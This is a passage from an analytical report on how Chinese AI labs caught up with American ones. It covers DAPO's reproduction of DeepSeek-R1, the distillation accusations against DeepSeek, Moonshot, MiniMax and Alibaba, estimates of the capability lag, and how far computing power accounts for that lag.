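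A lab that reads about these failures may save months, since many people in the field had thought both methods promising. But DeepSeek gave no scores for either method, and its researchers cautioned that failing did not prove the methods useless. A reader cannot tell whether the methods were flawed or DeepSeek tried them badly. Someone who had worked on them could at least say how close the attempts came to succeeding.

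### Could others rebuild R1 from the paper?

R1 soon became a test of whether other labs could repeat DeepSeek's success from its paper, as many wanted to do. The best-documented attempt is *DAPO*, which Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release.

DeepSeek had tried the R1-Zero method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. The DAPO team started from the same model and scored 30 with plain GRPO. They then looked for the causes of the gap and fixed them one at a time.

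| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, even in long answers | 42 |
| Replace problems whose answers were all right or all wrong | 50 |

The second fix changes a limit in GRPO that DeepSeek inherited from PPO. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much a token's probability can change at once, usually to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Rare tokens are often the ones that would take an answer in a new direction. Because they stayed rare, the model stopped exploring and its answers to a problem became nearly identical. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 28%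 and kept the lower limit unchanged.

The last fix brought the largest gain. As the model improved, there were more and more problems it got right on every attempt, and these provide no training signal under GRPO. The DAPO team therefore kept drawing new problems until every problem in the batch had both right and wrong answers.

Their final score of 50 is roughly equal to DeepSeek's 47, since AIME 2024 had only 30 problems and three points is about one problem. They needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek but saved less than half the computation, because the model also had to answer the problems they threw away.

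The DAPO team concluded that DeepSeek had probably left critical details out of the R1 paper. One was the value of the safety limit, which is missing from DeepSeek's January 2025 paper but appears in a revised version. *Nature* published the research later that year, according to a Nature Asia press release. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the limit to 10, or 1,000%, so a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.11. DeepSeek's researchers explain that a low limit makes the model worse and a high one can make training unstable. They credit the idea to Zhibin Gou, another former Microsoft intern.

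This setting was concealed knowledge in Collins's sense, and it can be written in one line. Knowing how to find such a setting is closer to a skill. The DAPO team noticed that the answers were becoming too similar, traced this to the limit and tested a remedy. They advised others to watch several measurements throughout training, because small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences. People who had run such experiments before would have recognized the signs sooner.

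Omitted details may not explain the whole gap between 30 and 47, because the DAPO team trained only on mathematics, while DeepSeek had also used programming and science problems. The step that helped the team most is not in the GRPO formula that DeepSeek published. They seem to have reached a similar result by a partly different method, like the Australian physicists who used tungsten wire instead of silk thread. DeepSeek's published score also helped, because a team that did not know 47 was possible might have accepted 30.

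ByteDance did this without hiring R1's authors. The name Xin Liu is on both papers, but it probably belongs to two people, since it is very common and *DeepSeek-R1* does not mark its Xin Liu as having left the company. The DAPO team did have experienced supervisors, including Wu Yonghui, formerly of Google, and Wei-Ying Ma, formerly of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. *DAPO* is therefore good evidence that R1's method could spread without its inventors, but not that a team with no foreign experience could have reproduced it.

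The evidence that other groups struggled is weaker than it looks. *DAPO* cites seven papers for similar difficulties in reproducing DeepSeek's results, but two date from 2024, before R1 existed, and another, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reports a success. Its team, from the Chinese start-up StepFun and Tsinghua, used PPO instead of GRPO and matched DeepSeek's result with the same Qwen model in about a tenth of the steps. Heung-Yeung Shum, a co-author, had once run Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. In April 2025 a ByteDance team reached 60% on AIME 2024 with a different version of PPO. In June the French company Mistral reported 73.6% on the same test for a larger model of its own, trained by reinforcement learning without another reasoning model's answers.

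In September, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 had influenced almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Few of the researchers who did that work can have learned the method from someone at DeepSeek.

The DAPO team matched DeepSeek's result within eight weeks of R1's release, so hiring one of R1's authors could have saved it at most eight weeks. But the team was repeating only one part of the work, on a model one twentieth the size of R1, and it had ByteDance's chips and engineers. A less experienced group might have taken far longer to work out why its model had stopped improving at a score of 30.

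## Whether the outputs of American models explain the results

A lab can also try to gain an American model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the American model's answers. If Chinese labs caught up mainly this way, their results would not show that publications are enough or that the labs had independent skill, because they would also have depended on access to American models.

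The term used to mean something narrower. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert traces it to a 2015 paper in which one network learned to match another's probabilities for every possible output. Suppose the stronger model, or teacher, gives "so" a 60% chance of being the next word, "thus" 30% and "but" 10%. In the original method the student learns all three numbers, but a paying customer usually sees only the word that comes out. Lambert therefore thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what labs do today. The student tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

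loss = −(sum over the teacher's words of log of the student's probability for that word)

The formula contains the teacher's words and nothing about how anyone built the teacher.

### The accusations

In January 2025, soon after R1's release, the press reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained the model on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI also began raising the matter privately, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work while training R1's successors. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised the source of their requests, and that employees had written programs to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

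Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the four | Main targets |
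|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.3% | Reasoning; grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 7.5% | Use of tools; programming; vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 28.7% | Programming; use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 63.5% | Software engineering; long tasks |

Anthropic says it identified the first three labs from network addresses and details of the requests, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It did not publish the records. An October 2026 report from the Washington think tank SCSP, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, warns that the counts cover different periods and that nobody has independently verified them.

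In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took up the accusation. He wrote that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale, which let them release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also wrote that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

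In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and describing distillation as the core of their strategy. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, and its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself but objects to false accounts and broken terms of use. These matter in law but do not affect what a lab can learn from the models' answers.

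The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but most of them are newer than both. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared in the second half of 2025. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released in the spring of 2025, or later models, but in that case most of the listed models played no part in how the original R1 came close to o1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have played a part.

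The dates are less of an obstacle to this explanation in Moonshot's case. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that put it ahead of DeepSeek in July 2026. If they are right, K3's success is partly due to Claude, and not only to Moonshot's money or its founder's years in America.

### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the researchers state that they trained V3-Base, the model underneath R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add any such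 text, even in the last phase of this training. According to Scientific American, they also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

The supplement also explains where R1's worked examples came from. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems. The researchers kept the readable ones with correct answers and used V3 to tidy them. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model imitated their versions, and people checked the results. Later, a partly trained R1 wrote about 600,000 examples, and V3 judged some answers that a simple program could not check. About 200,000 more, on subjects such as writing and translation, came partly from V3's fine-tuning data. The only models named in this account are DeepSeek's own.

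Yusuf Mahmood, who has written on AI policy for the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. Mahmood (2026) cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data. The *Nature* supplement describes external data, including competition problems and textbook questions, but it attributes the worked solutions to DeepSeek's models, so it does not support Mahmood's claim.

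Outsiders cannot confirm DeepSeek's account because the company has not published the training data. DeepSeek also buys data from other companies, according to a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, and a supplier could have used an American model without telling DeepSeek. The denial covers only V3-Base's training text and copied reasoning, but R1 also reused ordinary question-and-answer examples from V3. DeepSeek's report on V3 attributes many of those examples to an earlier model, V2.5, which leaves open what V2.5 was trained on.

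The OpenAI answers on the web may have helped R1 more than they first appear to. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct attempts, so the model must already get some problems right by chance. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if the right answer is among a model's 15 most likely guesses, training can move it to first place. V3-Base made unusually good guesses, and text written by other models may be part of the reason.

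However, V3-Base can hardly have learned to reason like o1 from these pages, since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. *DeepSeek-R1* also provides evidence from Qwen2-Math-7B, the Alibaba model that improved to 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B a month before o1 came out, so it cannot have learned from o1's answers. Its training data may have included answers from GPT-4, but so did the data for almost any model trained on recent web pages, including American models.

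### What answers can teach

DeepSeek's own experiments show how powerful distillation can be. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when researchers instead trained it on the 800,000 examples assembled for R1. A lab with access to enough good reasoning examples can therefore get a much better model of that size than it could train by itself, even if nobody there knows how to run reinforcement learning.

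The best evidence for crediting distillation with the Chinese labs' results is that American models' answers carry facts, style, and habits such as splitting a problem into steps and checking a result before going on. o1 and later models hid their reasoning, but a lab could still ask a model to write out steps that might have led to a finished answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek made such requests to Claude.

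A lab can also collect a model's judgements. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade responses against written criteria and using the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Someone at Anthropic had to work out how to make Claude a good judge, and a lab that collects Claude's grades benefits from that work without learning how it was done.

Distillation in general teaches engineers little about how to build the teacher model. The student model can pick up a way of solving problems that nobody has described, much as Collins's physicists learned to grease a thread by watching someone do it. But the engineers who run the training mainly learn how to collect and filter the teacher's answers.

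DeepSeek could not have learned most of what it had to work out for V3 from the outputs of American models. A reply from GPT-4 doesn't show a customer whether the network uses ordinary attention or something else, how OpenAI's engineers respond when the prediction error jumps, or how they keep thousands of chips from waiting for one another. DeepSeek's fixes for eight-bit training addressed a weakness in the particular Nvidia chips it used, which its engineers found by testing them. Even a lab that relies on distillation needs some of these skills, because it has to train a model good enough to learn from the outputs.

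If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude had produced 5,000 tokens, they would have totaled 750 million tokens. V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion, about 20,000 times as many. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples averaged about 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, so the exchanges would equal about 17% of that set. They could have had a real effect on the last stages of a model's training, but they could not have replaced pretraining. This rough comparison covers only size, since Anthropic did not date the exchanges or connect them to R1.

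By 2026, American models could also help with the engineering. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and improve its internal software. A programming assistant gives a lab more than answers to imitate, because it can find faults in the lab's own code, as an experienced recruit might. It is less likely to supply Anthropic's unpublished training methods, because the company has no reason to put them into Claude's training data. Such tools were also far weaker when DeepSeek built V3.

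### How much it mattered

Anthropic argues that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models. The three agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the labs' work. But the number of requests measures the labs' effort, and the agencies do not estimate how much worse the models would have been without the campaigns.

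The counts fit badly with the idea that distillation explains the labs' results. Moonshot's total was about 23 times DeepSeek's, yet the two had roughly equal models in April 2026. Alibaba's campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days, and that daily average was more than four times DeepSeek's entire total. If the volume of exchanges with Claude explained a model's quality, DeepSeek should have been far behind both. But DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models or avoided detection more often. Training on a few thousand well-chosen answers can also improve a model more than training on a million carelessly chosen ones.

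*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. It holds that losing access to those answers would not greatly slow the labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worse for independent labs than for large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. These are informed opinions, and nobody has tested them by training the same model with and without the American answers.

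The timing does little to support the agencies. SCSP's chart of overall test results shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The gap then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although the agencies say more Chinese labs had begun distilling by then. Distillation may still have kept the gap from growing further, and SCSP cautions that such data cannot separate the labs' own progress from what they copied.

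A ban on access would also leave the labs with other models to learn from. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to rely more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and query privately. A lab that learns from one of these is using codified knowledge. But if the open model's developers distilled Claude, some of what the lab learns would still come from Anthropic.

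### What distillation means for the necessity claim

Heavy distillation makes it harder to cite MiniMax or Alibaba as an example of independent skill. This is less of a problem for DeepSeek, because Anthropic attributed so few exchanges to it.

Distillation does little to support the view that frontier know-how can arrive only with people. If that view were right, a lab without experienced recruits should stall, so a lab that keeps up by collecting American models' answers is evidence against it. The answers reach the lab over the internet, without anyone moving to China, and can arrive faster than any recruit. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

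A defender of the necessity claim can reply that only the model's abilities have travelled, while the know-how needed to create them has stayed in San Francisco. That is often true, but it implies that a lab can get close to the frontier without this know-how, and so without anyone who brings it. The claim would then apply only to labs that want to create abilities before anyone else has them, because they have no better model to query.

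## How far the Chinese labs trail and what the lag shows

Every model to lead Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. The best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates for individual models in 2026 vary more. DeepSeek stated in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4 was three to six months behind when it appeared in April. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the lag at about eight months. In July, CAISI found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

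Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July and said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026). Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the lag to three to five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) got very different results from two indexes.

| Model | Estimate by | Basis | Lag |
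|---|---|---|---|
| V4, April 2026 | DeepSeek | Its own judgement | 3–6 months |
| V4 | CAISI | Scores DeepSeek published | About 2 months |
| V4 | CAISI | Tests CAISI chose | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Tests CAISI chose | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Unofficial score on Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
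| Kimi K3 | Interconnects | Informed judgement | 3–5 months |

People in the industry disagreed just as much. After K3's release, Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the model-ranking site Arena, guessed that Chinese labs were two to three months behind, while an unnamed Anthropic executive had said six to 12 months that same week, according to Phoenix News.

The lag may have grown again since then. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. Its score of 46 or 47 was about a fifth below theirs. Two weeks before K3.1 Pro appeared, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had reported a gap of only about 3%, the smallest on record. Neither percentage converts directly into months. In late November, Ahmed's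 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI treats models like students and test questions like exam questions of varying difficulty. Its statistical model assumes that:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then looks for the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. On its published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

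Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January. This isn't a direct comparison of China with America, but the leading open models in that period were mostly Chinese. Epoch's index uses similar statistics to the other group's, but their results differ because they use different tests.

V4's results show how much depends on the choice of test.

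| Test | Questions public? | V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | Yes | 32% | 71% |

A lab can train its models on problems like those in a well-known public test, and the questions may also end up in the training data by accident, but it cannot easily prepare for a test it has never seen. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on programming, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. However, V4 did worst on the hacking exercises, which are public, so secrecy does not explain everything. DeepSeek had not included those exercises in its own report, and developers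 tend to publish results from tests on which their models do well.

CAISI is part of a government that wants America to stay ahead, which is a reason to check its work. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, ran V4 on its own machines, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond.

K3's scores raise the same problem. In Moonshot's own selection of 35 tests, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none was a demanding test of pure mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. K3 did better on Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer. It placed above Opus 4.8 there and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

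The largest gap was in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's browser software into working attacks. K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

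Estimates of the lag also depend on which dates people compare. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking model of July 2025 scored about as well on Epoch's index as OpenAI's o3. The lag is three months if measured from o3's release in April 2025, but seven if measured from December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model and published scores. The released version differed slightly from the announced one, so the true lag is probably somewhere in between.

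American labs may also use a model internally for weeks or months before outsiders can test it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it for selected organizations. In July, scaling01 thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished training even better models and were holding them back. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but scaling01 argues that American labs spend longer on safety tests, which could make the real lag another month longer than it appears.

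All the lags in the table measure how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's present level. A forward lag is how long Chinese labs will take to reach today's best American level. Using trends on Epoch's index, scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The forward lag is longer because the best American models had improved unusually quickly, and it is less certain because it assumes that past trends will continue.

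### Three explanations

The labs could trail because they have less computing power, because unwritten know-how reaches them slowly, or because they prefer to follow directions that others have already shown to work. Each explanation also predicts things other than the lag.

| Explanation | What else we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Less computing power | Similar results from similar amounts of computation; trouble serving customers; a longer lag when chip controls tighten |
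| Slow arrival of know-how | Worse results even with equal computation; the largest gaps where labs publish least; shorter lags at labs with experienced recruits |
| A choice to follow | Small gaps on popular tests; few original methods; a lag that remains even when chips are plentiful |

V4's poor results on PortBench fit all three explanations. Training a model to complete long programming tasks takes a lot of computation, the leading labs say little about how they do it, and a lab that follows others will do best on widely watched tests. Computation is easier to examine than the other two because DeepSeek has published some of the figures.

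### How much computing power the labs used

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, equivalent to about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The main training on text took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the earlier research and trial runs, as well as the later work that turned V3 into R1.

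Outsiders can check the figure with a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For V3 this is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁴. American labs seldom publish the figures needed for this calculation, so estimates for their models are much less certain.

| Model | Released | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Epoch's confidence | Index score |
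|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 138.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |

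If Epoch's speculative figure is right, GPT-5 took about 14 times as much computation as Qwen3. It came out two weeks later and scored less than five points higher. Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much computation as R1 and scored about the same, although the version Epoch tested did not write out long reasoning as R1 does.

Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are the pair most closely matched in computation. They appeared within two weeks of each other, and Qwen3 scored almost six points higher. If Alibaba had lacked important know-how, we would expect its model to score lower. But this is a single pair, and OpenAI designed gpt-oss to be small and cheap to run, not to be its best model.

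Even the type of chip used to train V4 is in dispute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American officials say that DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. ChinaTalk describes the company as stuck with the older Hopper generation. Unlike its V3 report, DeepSeek's V4 report does not name the chips. Blackwell chips can work with four-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, so the type of chip makes a large difference.

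### What DeepSeek's staff say limits them

In 2024 Liang told Yu that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. When DeepSeek released V4, it said a shortage of high-end computing was limiting how many requests V4-Pro could handle, and that prices should fall once Huawei shipped enough of its new Ascend 950 systems. The V4 statement is evidence of a shortage, but it concerns serving customers, which a lab can cut back to protect training.

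Insiders told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, in an account that ChinaTalk partly translated, that DeepSeek had put off training image-generation models mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. They said it also had a serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was adapting its software to Huawei's chips and its staff disagreed about the direction of the work. So chip controls can slow a lab as well as limit its computing power, because its engineers must learn to use unfamiliar hardware.

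Nobody at OpenAI or Google could have brought DeepSeek much of that skill, because those labs do not train on Huawei chips. Wu and colleagues guessed in June 2026 that Chinese labs rarely used domestic chips for the main training of large models. DeepSeek may soon try, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily relayed by TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But supply will be tight. ChinaTalk compares Huawei's planned 2026 output of 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips, adjusted for quality, with one week of American production.

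The unconfirmed transcript of Liang's meeting with investors points to a different limit, a shortage of good annotated examples. Experienced recruits could bring knowledge of which examples to make and how to judge them.

Moonshot's researchers also have far less computing power than their American counterparts. Interconnects describes their shock at the suggestion that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand Nvidia H100s or the equivalent. Chinese labs have partly made up for this by using a larger share of their chips for training, since they had fewer customers to serve. That advantage may be disappearing, as demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers.

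### How much lag is left once computing power is allowed for

The lags that Epoch and CAISI report make no allowance for the computation used in training. A rough calculation shows how much difference it could make. Suppose two labs have equally good methods, but the American one uses *k* times as much computation. Let *g* be the factor by which the frontier's effective computation grows each year, counting both larger training runs and better methods. Then:

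lag in months = 12 × log *k* / log *g*

If training runs grow fourfold a year and better methods make each operation three times as useful, *g* is 12. These growth rates are assumptions, meant only to illustrate the size of the effect.

| American advantage in computation (*k*) | Lag it would cause |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.7 months |
| 8 times | 10.0 months |
| 14 times | About 13 months |

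An advantage of a little over four times would be enough to explain the seven-month average lag. The 14-fold difference between GPT-5 and Qwen3 would explain a lag nearly twice as long. If growth at the frontier were slower, the same difference would explain an even longer lag, about 18 months with *g* at six.

On these assumptions, computing power can account for the whole lag, and the Chinese labs are doing better than their chips would predict. Liang estimated in 2024 that Chinese labs needed four times as much computation to get the same result. If that were still true, they would effectively face a 55-fold disadvantage and should trail even further, by about 19 months. Either their methods have caught up since then or something else has helped them.

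Better methods are a plausible explanation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours tighter chip controls, thinks Chinese labs are largely keeping pace with American ones in efficiency. Moonshot says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its computation as K2 did. Distillation would also shorten the lag, and so would following other labs, which spares a lab many failed experiments. Either could hide a shortage of know-how, so the calculation cannot rule one out. It also covers only final training runs, and American labs probably have an even larger advantage in computation for experiments.

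Tighter controls will also help test whether a shortage of computing power causes the lag. McGuire argues that closing the loopholes would extend America's lead from months to years. EconoTimes reported in November that limits on computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's major models from six months to a year or more. If the lag grows as chips become scarcer, that will be evidence that computing power is the cause. But Ahmed says the labs also face a crackdown on distillation, and because the two pressures are arriving together, it will be hard to tell which one slowed them.

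Computing power and know-how are also partly substitutes. Labs build know-how by running experiments, so a lab with fewer chips learns more slowly and gains more from a recruit who remembers which experiments failed. If the recruit's advice doubled the value of the lab's computation, the lab would save 3.3 months according to the formula. Hiring the right people could therefore remove some of the lag that looks like the result of a chip shortage.

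### Labs with experience that still trail

Several experienced labs trail Moonshot, which suggests that missing know-how is not the main cause of the lag. Just after K3's release, Interconnects ranked Moonshot third among the leading developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta came sixth, a year after it had offered fortunes to rivals' researchers, and Google DeepMind came seventh. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines Lab, but Interconnects did not put its first model, Inkling, in K3's class.

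Thinking Machines is new and has much less money than OpenAI, so it may yet catch up. Google had not yet released its next large model, and the ranking is one analyst's judgement of the models available in a single month. Still, Google and Meta had experienced staff and abundant chips, and their position suggests that these are not enough without good decisions about what to build.

### Following and leading

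Interconnects argues that catching up is cheaper than leading, because American labs spend heavily on large steps that may fail. The leaders' releases also show everyone else what is possible, as o1 did for DeepSeek.

Whether Chinese labs follow by choice is less clear. Interconnects describes most of them as trying to build the best models they can, much like OpenAI or Anthropic. Liang said in 2024 that China should contribute to the technology instead of free-riding, and DeepSeek designed new architectures when it could have kept copying Llama. But a lab with few chips may still have to follow, partly because it lacks the computing power to run many large experiments that might fail.

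Chinese labs have also introduced methods that American companies later used. The clearest example is DeepSeek's GRPO. In 2025 Microsoft used it to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and Nvidia used it for its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. DeepSeek also released its reasoning model R1 a month before Anthropic released its first reasoning model. The Microsoft and Nvidia models were not at the frontier, however, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little for outsiders to know whether their best models use Chinese methods. There are therefore probably more cases than are publicly known.

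Other examples are harder to assign to one country. K3 uses a form of attention that needs less computation than standard attention. Moonshot developed it from Gated Delta Networks, a design that academic researchers introduced in late 2024. Alibaba's latest models and a model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle use related designs. American and Chinese labs drew on the same published research, and Moonshot was quick to make it work in a very large model.

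None of these methods put a Chinese model at the top of Epoch's index. K3 led some narrower rankings, such as one for building web pages, and matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. But thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that K3's unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the Chinese trend line. The Chinese labs have more often developed original methods than been first to reach new general abilities.

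### What a lag of months implies

A lab that cannot acquire the know-how behind new models should stall and fall another month behind every month. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had announced in September 2024. If DeepSeek had stalled at that level, it would have been 19 months behind when it released V4 in April 2026. Even on CAISI's less favourable estimate, it was only eight months behind.

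The leading labs moved from reasoning models to agents that carry out long tasks, and published little about how they trained either. Chinese labs kept closing in on these new targets, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that know-how must travel with people. A defender of that claim would have to show either that someone carried the recent know-how to DeepSeek each time, or that its models achieved the results without that know-how. The length of the lag doesn't support either reply.

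The speed claim doesn't have this difficulty, because it allows for a lab without experienced recruits to arrive late, as Chinese labs do. But if V4 reached GPT-5's level eight months late, people who knew how OpenAI had built GPT-5 could have saved DeepSeek at most eight months. The more of the delay was due to a shortage of chips, the less time they could have saved, except where their advice would have helped DeepSeek use its chips more efficiently. They might have helped most with agents and hacking, where the gaps on CAISI's tests were much wider than the average.
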